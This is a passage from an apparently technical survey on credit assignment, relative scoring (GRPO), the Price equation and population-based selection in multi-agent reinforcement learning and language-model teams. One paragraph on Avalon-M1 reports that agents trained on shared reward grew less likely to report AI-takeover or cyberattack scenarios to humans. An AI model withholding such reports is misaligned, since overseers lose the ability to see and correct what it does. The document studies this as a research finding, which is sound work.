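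|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.1 | −0.225 | −0.125 | 46.9% |
| Shared | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 75% |

The between-group term is the same in every row because, in this game, all three rewards give a team the same total. They differ in how they divide it among the members. Difference rewards give helpers more than their idle teammates, so selection within teams favours helping. Competition between teammates therefore favours selfish policies only when agents get ahead by exploiting the team rather than by helping it.

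Difference rewards also leave fewer idle agents than shared reward does. If one in a hundred copies of a cooperator is idle, the idle share under difference rewards settles at about 1.5% for any team size. Under shared reward, it settles at 14% in teams of ten and 75% in teams of a hundred.

Difference rewards could mislead a developer who uses contextual analysis. A regression on them gives a coefficient of 4 for an agent's own trait and 0 for its team's average, as if no agent had helped another. The developer can detect the help only by running the regression on what each agent earned in the game before the training method recalculated its reward.

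The main practical difficulty is finding out what would have happened without an agent. A developer may have to rerun the episode or train a model to estimate the outcome. Redundant agents also get no credit. If two agents both know the answer to a question, removing either one changes nothing, so both receive zero. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that when an agent's contribution depends on who else is present, no fixed number per agent can account for the value of every possible group.

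### Idle agents in teams of language models

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding under shared reward among five recurring failures in training teams of language models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied an example in detail in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*. One agent planned how to solve a maths problem and another carried out the steps. Both ran on the same network with different instructions, and training gave every turn of their conversation the same credit, based on the final answer.

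The researchers measured an agent's influence by blocking the network's access to one of that agent's messages and recording how much the next message changed. During training, the influence of the agent that carried out the steps rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. This agent often left its messages blank or repeated what the planner had written. Accuracy on a set of 500 problems was 75.0% before training and 74.4% afterwards. The drop was only three problems, but training on the shared reward had failed to produce useful teamwork.

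Zhang and colleagues trace part of this failure to the training algorithm, which divided the credit for each conversation by the number of turns. Each turn of a correct two-turn conversation therefore counted twice as much as a turn of a correct four-turn one. Conversations with an idle agent tended to be shorter, so the update favoured them even when the reward was the same.

Removing the division helped but did not solve the problem. The researchers also gave extra credit to messages that influenced later ones, and trained the second agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that would help. With all three changes, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 58.4%, compared with 52.0% for the original team and 55.1% for a single trained agent. Influence is an imperfect substitute for contribution to the result, since a misleading message can also be very influential. *Counterfactual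 Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) comes closer to a difference reward by comparing the team's reward with what it would be if one agent were removed.

Ben-Gal and Tong tested whether such a signal reduces noise. Several language-model agents answered the same maths problem, and a router chose one answer to be graded. They prove that subtracting an estimate of the result without a given agent leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, so the subtraction can help only by reducing noise. Before training, the noise of their contribution signal was 0.41 times that of shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine.

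In teams of nine, identical copies of an agent learned from different signals under the same random conditions, so that chance affected them equally. The copy trained on the contribution signal improved more than the copy trained on shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one learning rate, 4 of 10 copies trained on shared reward finished more than five percentage points less accurate than they started, while none of those trained on the contribution signal did. In teams of three, contribution signals had no clear benefit. The agents never interacted, and the router in the nine-agent teams chose at random, so the experiment tested how noise affects learning rather than how agents work together. A poor estimate of an agent's contribution can also add more noise than it removes. With a router that had learned which answers to prefer, one estimate was about 15 times as noisy as shared reward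 by the end of training.

Shared reward has nevertheless worked in a larger system. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of up to nine language-model agents, in which a "CEO" hired specialists and the agents communicated through a message board. The algorithm compared each organisation's total reward with the totals from other attempts at the same task and gave every agent in the organisation the same credit. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

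All the agents in an organisation used the same network, as in a cloned team, and Zarov and colleagues compare the network's weights to a gene pool. But one of the two agents that Zhang and colleagues studied became idle even though they also shared a network. Other features of Avalon-M1's training may explain the difference. Deadlines made parallel work valuable, a penalty discouraged organisations from hiring too few agents, and in some environments the algorithm ignored runs that earned nothing. The rise in offers of help is also weaker evidence of teamwork than the rise in scores, because the help offered may not be useful.

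The trained agents also became less open with people outside the team. In two of three test scenarios, one about an AI takeover and one about a cyberattack, they became less likely to report the problem to humans as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suggest this happened because training never rewarded such reports, though they did not test that explanation. But the trained agents almost never took harmful actions in safety tests, and at least 99% of those asked to sign a falsified safety report refused.

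## What changes when agents are scored relative to one another?

Many methods for training language models now use relative scores, as Avalon-M1's did. These scores affect the level at which training selects, because an agent competes with whoever is in its comparison set. If the set is its own teammates, the agent can improve its score by doing better or by making them do worse.

### Subtracting the average of a comparison set

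The best-known method of this kind is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 to improve mathematical reasoning. As *MarsRL* (2025) explains, the model writes several responses to the same question. Each response's score, called its group-relative advantage, is its reward minus the set's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the set's rewards. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The "group" is this set of responses, which need not be a team.

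The law of total covariance, a standard result in statistics, shows what the subtraction does. For any division of agents or responses into sets,

Cov(r, z) = Cov(set's average r, set's average z) + E(Cov(r, z) within each set)

This is the same split as in the two-level Price equation, with reward r in place of fitness. Once the algorithm subtracts each set's average, every set has an average score of zero, so the first term is zero. The second term stays the same, because subtracting a constant within each set doesn't change the covariance there. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each set counts but leaves the first term at zero. Policies therefore compete only within comparison sets, as agents do when every team gets the same number of places in the next round.

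Dropping the first term does little harm when one model answers questions alone. If each response's reward depends only on that response, then in random sets of K responses to a question, the first term is 1/K of the total and has the same sign as the second, so dropping it only makes the training step slightly smaller. In a team whose members affect one another's rewards, the two terms can have opposite signs, and dropping the first can reverse the direction of training.

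### Three comparison sets in the public-good game

In the earlier example, teams have ten agents, and each agent's individual reward is bZ − cz, with b = 5 and c = 1. A developer could compare three things.

- **Teammates in the same episode.** The team's average reward is (b − c)Z, and subtracting it from an agent's reward leaves −c(z − Z). The benefit b cancels because every member receives it equally. Cooperating raises z by 1 and Z by 1/n, so it changes the agent's score by −c(1 − 1/n) = −0.9.
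- **The agent's own alternative samples.** The agent chooses several times in the same situation, and the algorithm compares the results. Cooperating changes its reward by b/n − c = −0.5.
- **Whole teams in parallel runs.** The algorithm compares each team's average reward with the averages of other teams attempting the same task, and gives every member its team's score. Cooperating changes that score by (b − c)/n = +0.4.

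In the last two cases, the average usually includes the run that the algorithm is scoring. With eight runs, this makes the change one eighth smaller but doesn't alter its sign.

| What the algorithm compares | Effect of cooperating on the score | Matching part of the Price equation when half the agents cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Teammates' individual rewards | −0.9 | Within-group term, −0.225 |
| One agent's alternative actions | −0.5 | Total, −0.125 |
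| Whole teams' average rewards | +0.4 | Between-group term, 0.1 |

The first and third effects add up to the second. Multiplying each effect by the trait's variance, 0.25, gives the terms calculated earlier for individual reward in random teams. The developer's choice of comparison set determines which part of the Price equation drives training.

Scoring agents against their teammates can discourage cooperation even when cooperating benefits the agent itself. If b were 1,000, an agent would earn 99 more by cooperating than by defecting, but its relative score would still be 0.9 lower.

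The outcome also depends on the reward. If teammates share one reward, comparing them gives each a score of zero, so the algorithm learns nothing from the episode. Under difference rewards, which give a cooperator 4 and a defector 0 in this game, comparing teammates raises a cooperator's score by 3.6.

### Which comparisons published methods make

Most of the recent multi-agent versions of GRPO compare whole teams. In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write and code together. They ran each task several times in parallel, subtracted the average joint return from each run's joint return, and updated every agent with the result. *Dr. MAS* (2026) and *DecArena* (2026) also give every agent's outputs the score of the whole run, and *MAGRPO* (2026) does so for agents that control a wireless network. These methods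 select between teams, so idle members still share the credit.

Other methods, such as *Stronger-MAS* (2025), compare several candidate actions that one agent generates for the same prompt. This favours actions that increase the developer's chosen reward, so the effect on cooperation depends on whether that reward is individual or shared.

The formula in *M²GRPO* (2026), a method for underwater robots that pursue a target, likewise subtracts each robot's own average return across parallel environments. However, the paper's explanation describes normalising returns "across agents within each parallel group". That would compare teammates with one another, which can favour the opposite behaviour. A developer should check the code as well as the description to find the level at which such a method selects.

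*GRPO-GCC* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests the own-samples case in a public goods game with 40,000 agents on a grid. Each agent belonged to five overlapping groups of five, and a cooperator contributed 1 to each. For each agent, the algorithm sampled eight actions and compared them with one another. A cooperator gets back a fifth of its multiplied contribution, so cooperating raises its own payoff only if the multiplier is above 5. With plain GRPO, cooperation ended at 0% below that value and at 100% above it. The boundary was less sharp over 50 repeated runs, where the 95% confidence interval for cooperation at a multiplier of 4.8 ran from 15% to 77%. If the algorithm had compared the five members of a group with one another, defecting would have scored better at any multiplier.

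In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) compared team and individual scoring in teams of four agents that ran on the same small language model. Each agent held a private number, and a team succeeded if any member submitted the complete list in order. When the algorithm compared the team's reward across eight parallel teams, 93% of teams succeeded after training. In a control condition, each agent earned a reward only for its own correct list, and the algorithm compared all 32 agents from the eight teams. Of those teams, 13% succeeded. During their training, more and more agents read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually stopped sending them.

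The control changed both the reward and the comparison set, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The public-good game suggests that the reward mattered more. If the algorithm compares the individual rewards of all 80 agents in eight teams of ten, cooperating lowers an agent's score by 0.55, close to the 0.5 drop when it compares the agent's own samples. Adding more teams brings the drop closer to 0.5 but never makes cooperating raise the score.

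In Jha and colleagues' second task, agents searched a maze for an exit. Individual reward worked about as well as team reward, though each condition had only one training run. The researchers attribute the similar results to teammates' reports helping each agent find the exit. But only the first agent to reach the exit earned the individual reward, so a report could also help a rival. The maze agents may have kept sharing because they had first learned from demonstrations in which explorers shared their findings. The agents with private numbers had no demonstrations.

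### Why relative scores can reward spite

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, derive a general formula for comparison sets whose members affect one another's rewards. Apart from a constant factor, GRPO trains each member to increase

effect on its own reward + α × total effect on the other members' rewards, with α = −1/(K − 1)

An ordinary policy gradient that uses each member's own reward has α = 0, and one that increases the set's total reward has α = 1. In the ten-agent public-good game, cooperating lowers the agent's own reward by 0.5 and raises the other nine agents' combined reward by 4.5. The formula gives −1 for GRPO, −0.5 for α = 0 and +4 for α = 1. GRPO's average includes the agent's own reward, which changes the −1 to the −0.9 calculated above.

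Because α is negative, harming other members counts as a gain. Suppose an action lowers an agent's reward by 0.5 and each of its nine teammates' rewards by 1. Everyone is worse off, but the agent gains 0.5 relative to each teammate, so relative scoring favours the action. Biologists call behaviour that harms both the actor and others spite, whether or not the harm is intended. Gao and colleagues connect their result to work on small populations by W. D. Hamilton in 1970 and the economist Mark Schaffer in 1988. In a small population, an individual can spread by lowering its rivals' success more than its own.

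In Hamilton's rule, a member's relatedness to the rest of its set is −1/(K − 1), the same as α, because differences from the set's average add up to zero. If one member is above the set's average by some amount, the other K − 1 members are, on average, below it by that amount divided by K − 1. In a set of two, selection favors harming the other member whenever the victim loses more than the actor. In a set of a hundred, it favors harming a single rival only if the rival loses more than 99 times as much as the actor. Larger sets give less protection against actions that harm everyone else at once, such as polluting a shared river, than against harm to a single rival.

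Gao and colleagues tested the formula on alternative responses from one model, not on separate agents. Some training methods keep a model's answers varied by rewarding responses for differing from one another. When two responses differ, both earn the same bonus, so subtracting their average reward cancels the bonus. They trained a model to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and rewarded it for matching the real distribution of answers. With two responses per question, GRPO made the model give the most popular answer almost every time, and its error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. With four or eight responses, the error was still 0.18. A corrected method, which applies a difference reward to responses by crediting each with its contribution to the set's reward, reduced the error to 0.08 with two responses. Gao and colleagues note that comparisons between independent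 team runs, such as those of Liu and colleagues, do not have this problem.

### One table of language models

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in games between commercial language models. Six players started with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroyed all their savings with a fixed probability. A fair share was 2 units per round. Unless catastrophe was certain, a player that contributed less than another in its group had the higher expected payoff of the two, whether or not the group reached its target.

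The researchers recorded the payoffs of five models in different mixtures and used them to simulate selection. In the simulation, an agent was more likely to switch to another agent's model if the other agent earned more. The models themselves didn't learn, so selection changed only how common each model was.

When the whole population was one table of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least relative to the others at its table. It usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which could leave the table just short of the target. With a 0.9 risk of catastrophe, selected groups met the target in 47% of games, against 76% for groups whose model was chosen at random. Both figures average the models' success rates when each played with copies of itself, and the 47% weights each model by its long-run share of the simulated population.

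In a population of 30 that mixed at random between tables, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. That model almost always contributed exactly its fair share, and groups of its copies met the target every time. The winner changed when the population grew from six agents to seven at a risk of 0.9, and when it reached eight at a risk of 0.5.

The recorded payoffs at a risk of 0.9 show why one extra agent can matter. Six copies of Gemini earn 20 each. If Qwen replaces one of them, it earns 9.52 and the remaining five earn 9.16 on average. Qwen earns less than half of what a Gemini agent would have earned in its place but still comes out ahead of the rest of the population, which is spite in the biological sense. In a population of seven, each Gemini agent has a one-in-six chance of being in a group without Qwen and earning 20, which raises Gemini's average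 to 10.97 and puts Qwen behind. In a population of 30, Gemini's average is 18.1.

A population of one table has only a within-group term, while in a larger population differences between tables can also affect selection. Huynh and colleagues caution that population size also affects how a new model spreads, so the comparison set isn't the only thing that changes. The result has other limits. At a risk of 0.1, Qwen won in both populations. When payoff differences only weakly influenced copying, no model dominated the one-table population, and GPT-5.6 Luna narrowly led at moderate and high risk. Removing one of the five models could also change the winner.

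The larger population was enough to favour cooperation at high risk because contributing was in each agent's own interest. If everyone else in the group contributes a fair share, a player that withholds 2 units keeps 22 instead of 20, but a 0.9 risk of losing them reduces its expected payoff to 2.2. In the public-good game, defecting raises an agent's payoff even when it isn't scored against its teammates, so enlarging the comparison set would not be enough to favour cooperation.

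## What does copying the best agents in a population select for?

Agents in population-based training also learn between rounds of copying, unlike the language models in Huynh and colleagues' simulation. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to tune hyperparameters, the settings that govern learning, such as the size of each gradient step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for teams of language models, partly because it can discover useful specialised roles. What the method selects for depends on how the developer scores the agents and what the agents learn between rounds.

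### Train, score, copy, perturb

The agents train in parallel, and each repeats four steps. The details below come from Jaderberg and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, which used populations of 10 to 80 agents.

1. **Train.** The agent learns by gradient descent for between 1 and 10 million steps in its environment.
2. **Score.** The algorithm averages the agent's reward over its last ten episodes.
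3. **Copy.** An agent that scores in the bottom fifth of the population takes on the weights and hyperparameters of an agent drawn at random from the top fifth.
4. **Perturb.** The algorithm multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2.

If all the agents reach the copying step together, those in the bottom fifth have a fitness of 0 and those in the middle have a fitness of 1. Agents in the top fifth keep their own places and fill one more each on average, so their fitness is 2. The selection term is then

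Cov(w, z) = 0.2 × (average trait of the top fifth − average trait of the bottom fifth)

The next table shows the results of applying this rule to the ten-agent game, with two teams of ten and each agent scored on its own reward. The last column gives the earlier result for a developer who kept only the ten best of the twenty agents.

| Cooperators in each team | Between-group term | Within-group term | Cooperation after replacing the bottom fifth | Cooperation after keeping the best ten |
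|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 50% | 80% |
| 6 and 4 | 0.04 | −0.24 | 30% | 0% |

In the first row, the top four agents are the richer team's two defectors and two of its cooperators. Half of the bottom four are also cooperators, so the two terms cancel. Both copying rules rank agents by individual reward, but one leaves cooperation unchanged and the other raises it to 80%, so the result depends on the cutoff as well as the score.

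Training and perturbation belong in the transmission term. Copies inherit what their parent has learned, which biologists call Lamarckian inheritance. Perturbation changes a copy's hyperparameters but not its weights, so it affects the copy's behavior only through what the copy learns next.

The split between selection and transmission depends on when the developer measures the trait. Suppose two agents both start by cooperating half the time. One learns to cooperate 70% of the time, the other learns nothing, and a copy of the first then replaces the second. Average cooperation rises by 20 percentage points. If the developer measures the trait before training, the agents have the same trait, so the selection term is zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole rise. If the developer treats training and copying as separate stages, learning contributes 10 points and selection contributes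 the other 10. Measuring the trait both before and after training allows the second calculation, which shows more clearly what copying did.

Luck can produce some of the selection term. Jaderberg and colleagues note that the method quickly spreads the weights of agents that happened to explore well. This helps a single agent learn a difficult task, but it also spreads any other trait the lucky agent has. Populations of ten or fewer agents gave more varied and sometimes worse results, while populations of 20 to 40 improved consistently. The researchers also tried a stricter rule that let an agent copy another only if the difference between their last ten scores was statistically significant.

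### When learning and copying use different scores

The score used for copying can differ from the objective used for learning, although Jaderberg and colleagues say the two should be correlated. In one of their experiments, translation networks learned by gradient descent, but the algorithm copied them according to their BLEU scores, a measure of translation quality that gradient descent usually can't optimise directly.

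Learning and selection can push in opposite directions when agents work in teams. Suppose agents learn from individual reward, and each period of training lowers everyone's probability of cooperating by 5 percentage points. The developer then scores agents by their team's result and replaces the bottom fifth with copies of the top fifth. If the top fifth cooperate 60% of the time and the bottom fifth 40%, copying raises the average by 4 points. Cooperation therefore falls by 1 point per round, even though selection favours it.

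Copying twice as often would halve the loss from learning, to 2.5 points. If the gap between the top and bottom fifths stayed the same, cooperation would then rise by 1.5 points per round. But the gap may well shrink, because more frequent copying makes agents more alike and leaves them less time to diverge.

*Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024) studies this balance in a public goods game. The agents used Q-learning, and at every step each agent had a fixed probability of being replaced by a copy of another, with agents that earned higher payoffs more likely to be copied. At a replacement probability of 1%, an agent learns for 100 steps on average before it is replaced. Mintz and Fu describe the combination as a form of multi-level selection, because actions compete within each agent while agents compete with one another. In one game,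 more frequent replacement either increased contributions or made little difference, depending on how much the agents explored. All the agents played in a single group, so none of this effect came from selection between groups.

A much larger system deliberately used different scores for learning and copying. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to take each other's flags. Each five-minute game ends in a single win or loss, which gives an agent very little information about which actions helped. Each agent therefore learned from an internal reward, a weighted sum of points for events such as capturing a flag. Population-based training adjusted the weights and copied agents according to how often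 their teams won.

An internal reward that taught an agent to chase points at its team's expense would tend to lower the agent's win rate, so copying would select against that reward. Agents trained on the win signal alone learned nothing, and agents with hand-designed internal rewards stopped improving at a lower level than agents trained with the full method. Those trained with the full method won more often than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents.

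Teammates in Capture the Flag share each result, and idle agents can persist under any shared reward. The algorithm made this less likely by drawing new teams from the population for every game, so that an idle agent lowered the win rate of every team it joined. The public-good game gives a rough idea of how much redrawing teams helps. In random teams of ten, a cooperator's average advantage of 0.4 was smaller than the standard deviation of 0.63 between teams. Averaging over 100 newly drawn teams reduces that deviation to 0.06, whereas playing 100 games with the same teammates would not reduce it.

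### Evolving the rewards that agents learn from

In Capture the Flag, each agent's internal reward depended only on its own points. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) evolved internal rewards that also depended on how well other players did. They trained populations of 50 agents, five to a game, on two apple-picking dilemmas like those described earlier. In Cleanup, somebody has to clean the water before apples will grow, and in Harvest, picking too quickly destroys the supply. Players could also give up 1 point to fine another player 50 points.

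Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and in most conditions also a reward network. The reward network was a very small neural network that took all five players' recent rewards as input and produced a bonus or penalty. The policy learned from the agent's own apples and fines plus this bonus or penalty. Fitness was a moving average of the apples an agent collected minus its fines, and did not include the reward network's output. A bonus for other players' apples therefore did not itself make an agent more likely to be copied.

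The researchers compared two ways of choosing players. Random matching drew five agents from the population. Assortative matching ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks. The ranking used the time an agent had spent cleaning in Cleanup, and how far its return fell below the average of the players in its game in Harvest.

In another condition, all five players in a game shared one reward network, drawn from a separate population of reward networks. The algorithm still copied policies according to individual return, but it copied reward networks according to the total return of all five players.

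| Reward network | Matching | Total reward in Cleanup | Total reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| One per agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by all five players | Random | Very high | Very high |

A group earns a total of 400 in Harvest if everyone picks as fast as possible. The zero in Cleanup means that nobody cleaned enough for apples to grow. Ranking individuals makes this outcome likely, because a player who is away cleaning collects fewer apples than its teammates and so is more likely to be replaced by a copy of one that kept picking.

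Giving each agent its own reward network does not remove this disadvantage. A network that rewards its agent for other players' apples may lead the agent to clean, but the other four players get most of the benefit. In random groups of five drawn from 50 agents, only about 18% of the variance in any trait lies between groups. Assortative matching could raise that share to as much as 99% if agents' traits were evenly spaced and the ranking were perfect. Networks that encourage cleaning would then compete mainly with networks in other groups, where fewer players clean and fewer apples grow.

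However, assortment alone had no effect, probably because learning kept removing the variation that selection needed. Without a reward network, every policy learned from its own apples, so a policy that happened to clean a lot would soon learn to stop. A reward network stays fixed while the policy learns, so it can keep rewarding cleaning. Selection for cooperation therefore needed both differences between groups and a heritable trait that individual learning did not erase.

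Assortative matching is hard to use more generally because it requires a reliable measure of cooperation. The measure used in Harvest would also classify an incompetent picker as cooperative. Shared reward networks don't need such a measure. All five players use the same network, so no network can gain at another's expense within a game, and the within-group term for reward networks is zero. Sharing the network probably mattered more than scoring it on the group's total, because a network's average return per player is a fifth of that total and would rank the networks in the same order. Cloned robot teams gave the same result under individual and team selection for a similar reason.

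The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, a network only had to treat other players' rewards as rewarding. In Harvest, the network had two large weights with opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a more complex preference that also discouraged over-picking. The networks worked better when they used players' recent rewards than when they used players' own predictions of future reward. The study assumed that every agent could see every other agent's rewards perfectly, which is often untrue outside a simulation. Its error bars show variation among agents in a population, so they don't measure how much the results would differ between training runs.

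### Which agents form a group?

Wang and colleagues say that shared reward networks were inspired by group selection but differ from the standard case because policies constantly switch reward networks. In the standard case, a group's members stay together long enough for the group's success to determine how many copies they leave. In this experiment, a policy might play under different reward networks in consecutive episodes.

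The two-level Price equation requires each individual to belong to one group. If the developer defines a group as all the policies that play under one reward network, the same 50 policies will appear in every group over time. The average of any policy trait will then be almost the same in every group, so the between-group term will be close to zero. That result would be correct but misleading, because competition between reward networks made the policies cooperate.

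Using two equations, one for each population, is clearer. In the equation for reward networks, the selection term favours networks that raise the group's total. In the equation for policies, the selection term is based on individual return and may favour free-riding, while the transmission term contains everything the policies learn. If cooperation rises because policies learn from better reward networks, the rise appears in the policies' transmission term, even though selection among reward networks caused it.

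A second difficulty affects any population whose members keep changing teammates. Wang and colleagues measured an agent's fitness with a moving average that gave each new episode a weight of one in a thousand, so it reflected on the order of a thousand games. Over that many random groups of five, the average trait of an agent's groups is almost exactly one fifth of its own trait plus four fifths of the population average. An agent's own trait therefore predicts its average group trait almost perfectly, and contextual analysis can't separate the effects of the two.

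Recording every player in every episode solves this problem. The developer can then treat the five players in an episode as the group and calculate both selection terms with returns in place of fitness. The developer must still check how returns affected copying, because the same average returns can lead to different numbers of copies when the copying rule has a sharp cutoff.

### A selection term from pairwise copying

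Jung, Asnacios and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*, derive a selection term from a copying rule that needs no central ranking. Their agents represent very simple robots, and a policy is one or more numbers that control how a robot moves. Each robot keeps a running average of what it has observed and calculates a reward from this memory. When two robots communicate, one becomes the teacher and the other copies its policy and memory. The probability that the first robot is the teacher is

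p = ½(1 + tanh(α(R₁ − R₂)))

where R₁ and R₂ are the robots' rewards and α determines how strongly reward affects copying. Robots with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being the teacher. For small α, the curve is nearly a straight line, and p is about ½ + ½α(R₁ − R₂).

After copying, both robots have the teacher's trait. The expected change in the pair's average trait is therefore

(p − ½)(z₁ − z₂) ≈ ½α(R₁ − R₂)(z₁ − z₂)

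Over all random pairs, the average of (R₁ − R₂)(z₁ − z₂) is twice the covariance of reward and trait, so the average change is α Cov(R, z). The covariance follows from the rule for who copies whom, so nobody has to define fitness in advance. If robots could copy only teammates, the same calculation would give α times the within-group term, and differences between teams would have no effect.

Jung and colleagues' full equation for the average policy adds a term for random mutations to this covariance. Mutations are equally likely to raise or lower a policy, so they usually leave the average unchanged. They shift the average only when many policies lie near a limit. For example, if a robot's speed setting can't go below zero, mutations near zero can only raise it.

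The theory also shows how copying can keep a population from reaching its target. In one model, robots earned more reward the closer their remembered velocity was to a target. Robots that responded more strongly to the force driving them also had noisier velocities. Copying therefore favoured robots that moved slightly too slowly but more consistently, and the population settled below the target velocity. Frequent copying increased this error, but only if robots copied the teacher's memory as well as its policy. In population-based training, the algorithm scores a copy again after perturbing it, although the copy will at first behave the same as its parent.

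Several assumptions limit how well the theory applies to teams. It treats copying as a linear function of reward, whereas in many robot experiments the better performer is almost always the teacher. It leaves out physical interactions between agents and individual learning. It also assumes that a policy's reward does not depend on how common the policy is. This fails in a social dilemma, where defecting earns the most reward when there are many cooperators to exploit. The covariance still describes a single round of copying in such a game, but the developer has to recalculate it as the population changes.

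### Groups of four and groups of 64

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same S-shaped curve for copying, with α = 0.5, in a simulation of 512 users who each have an AI assistant. Each user chose one of three language models and told it to be "Collective" or "Selfish", or gave it a similar instruction. The models had written their strategies in advance as computer programs that could respond to how many other players had cooperated in earlier rounds.

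In each generation, users played four games of 20 rounds in random groups. Each user then looked at one other user and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other had earned more. Small random changes kept every option available. The simulation ran 100 times for 2,000 generations with groups of 4 and again with groups of 64.

The agents played three games. In the public goods game, each contribution is doubled and divided equally among the group. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the players contribute. In the shared-resource game, players choose how much to harvest from a stock that regrows. Welfare in the table runs from 0% for the worst possible group result to 100% for the best.

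| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish users dominated all three games in groups of 64, but Collective users remained common in the public goods and shared-resource games in groups of 4. Willis and colleagues say this was "likely due to group selection", because small groups more often consist entirely of Collective users and may then do much better than other groups. When half the users are Collective, one in sixteen groups of 4 is entirely Collective, while a group of 64 practically never is.

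In the Price equation, this argument corresponds to the variance between groups. Relatedness in random groups of n is about 1/n, so the share of variance that lies between groups is about 16 times larger in groups of 4 than in groups of 64. Willis and colleagues did not measure this variance or calculate the two selection terms. The figures below use their public goods payoffs for a population split equally between players who always cooperate and players who always defect, with reward in place of fitness.

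| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Between-group term | 0.063 | 0.004 |
| Within-group term | −0.188 | −0.246 |
| Total | −0.125 | −0.242 |

The larger between-group term in small groups weakens selection against cooperation but does not reverse it, so differences between random groups are not enough to explain why Collective users remained common. Their strategies also responded to other players. In the public goods game, typical Collective strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated if at least one of three other players had cooperated in the previous round. Each player makes up a third of the players that every other player responds to in a group of 4, but less than 2% in a group of 64. Small groups therefore make it easier for a player to encourage others to cooperate, and they also increase the variance between groups.

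The 40% share of Collective users in the public goods game also calls for caution, because they would average 50% if copying were random, as in a neutral run. Selection there therefore worked against Collective users, only less strongly than in large groups. Willis and colleagues also varied how strongly payoffs affected copying. If group selection had favoured Collective users, stronger selection should have made them more common, but in groups of 4 it generally made them less common.

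| Strength of selection | Collective users, public goods | Collective users, shared resource | Welfare, shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53% | 61% | 83% |
| 1 (main experiment) | 40% | 56% | 91% |
| 4 | 18% | 12% | 94% |

In the shared-resource game, welfare rose while the share of Collective users fell. Under the strongest selection, 87% of users had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with a Selfish instruction. In groups of 4, that model's strategies preserved the resource well even when every player had received a Selfish instruction. Selection had favoured a model that harvested sustainably regardless of the instruction. A developer who used the instruction as the trait in the Price equation would conclude that cooperation had nearly disappeared. Measuring how often each strategy cooperated would avoid this mistake.

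Playing 16 games per generation instead of 4 barely changed the results. Willis and colleagues had reasoned that fewer games would strengthen group selection, because averaging over many games removes the effect of landing in a lucky group. The calculation for pairwise copying suggests why the number of games made little difference. The probability of copying stayed between 27% and 73% even at the largest possible payoff gap, and within that range it is nearly linear in the gap. The expected change therefore depends almost entirely on each type's average payoff, which is the same however many random groups each user joins. The number of games could matter much more under a sharp cutoff, such as replacing the bottom fifth.

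Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found more cooperation in populations of 12 agents that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Four language models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies under three styles of prompt, and agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. When the three types started in equal numbers, the all-cooperative outcome was the most common in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral outcome was narrowly the most common in the other two. When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and 10% of actions were random errors, aggressive agents took over in 52% to 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected from random copying.

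Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the copying rule explains the contrast with Willis and colleagues' results. The number of players in each game could also explain it. In a pair, a player can punish a defector without harming anyone else, and the two-player games lasted 1,000 rounds. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned about 1.1 per round against its cooperative ones, while two cooperative strategies earned 3 each. In the public goods game with groups of 64, the same model's selfish strategies made up 65% of the population. Players in that game could see only how many others had cooperated and could not punish a particular defector.

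## Where has machine learning already used the Price equation, and how far did it get?

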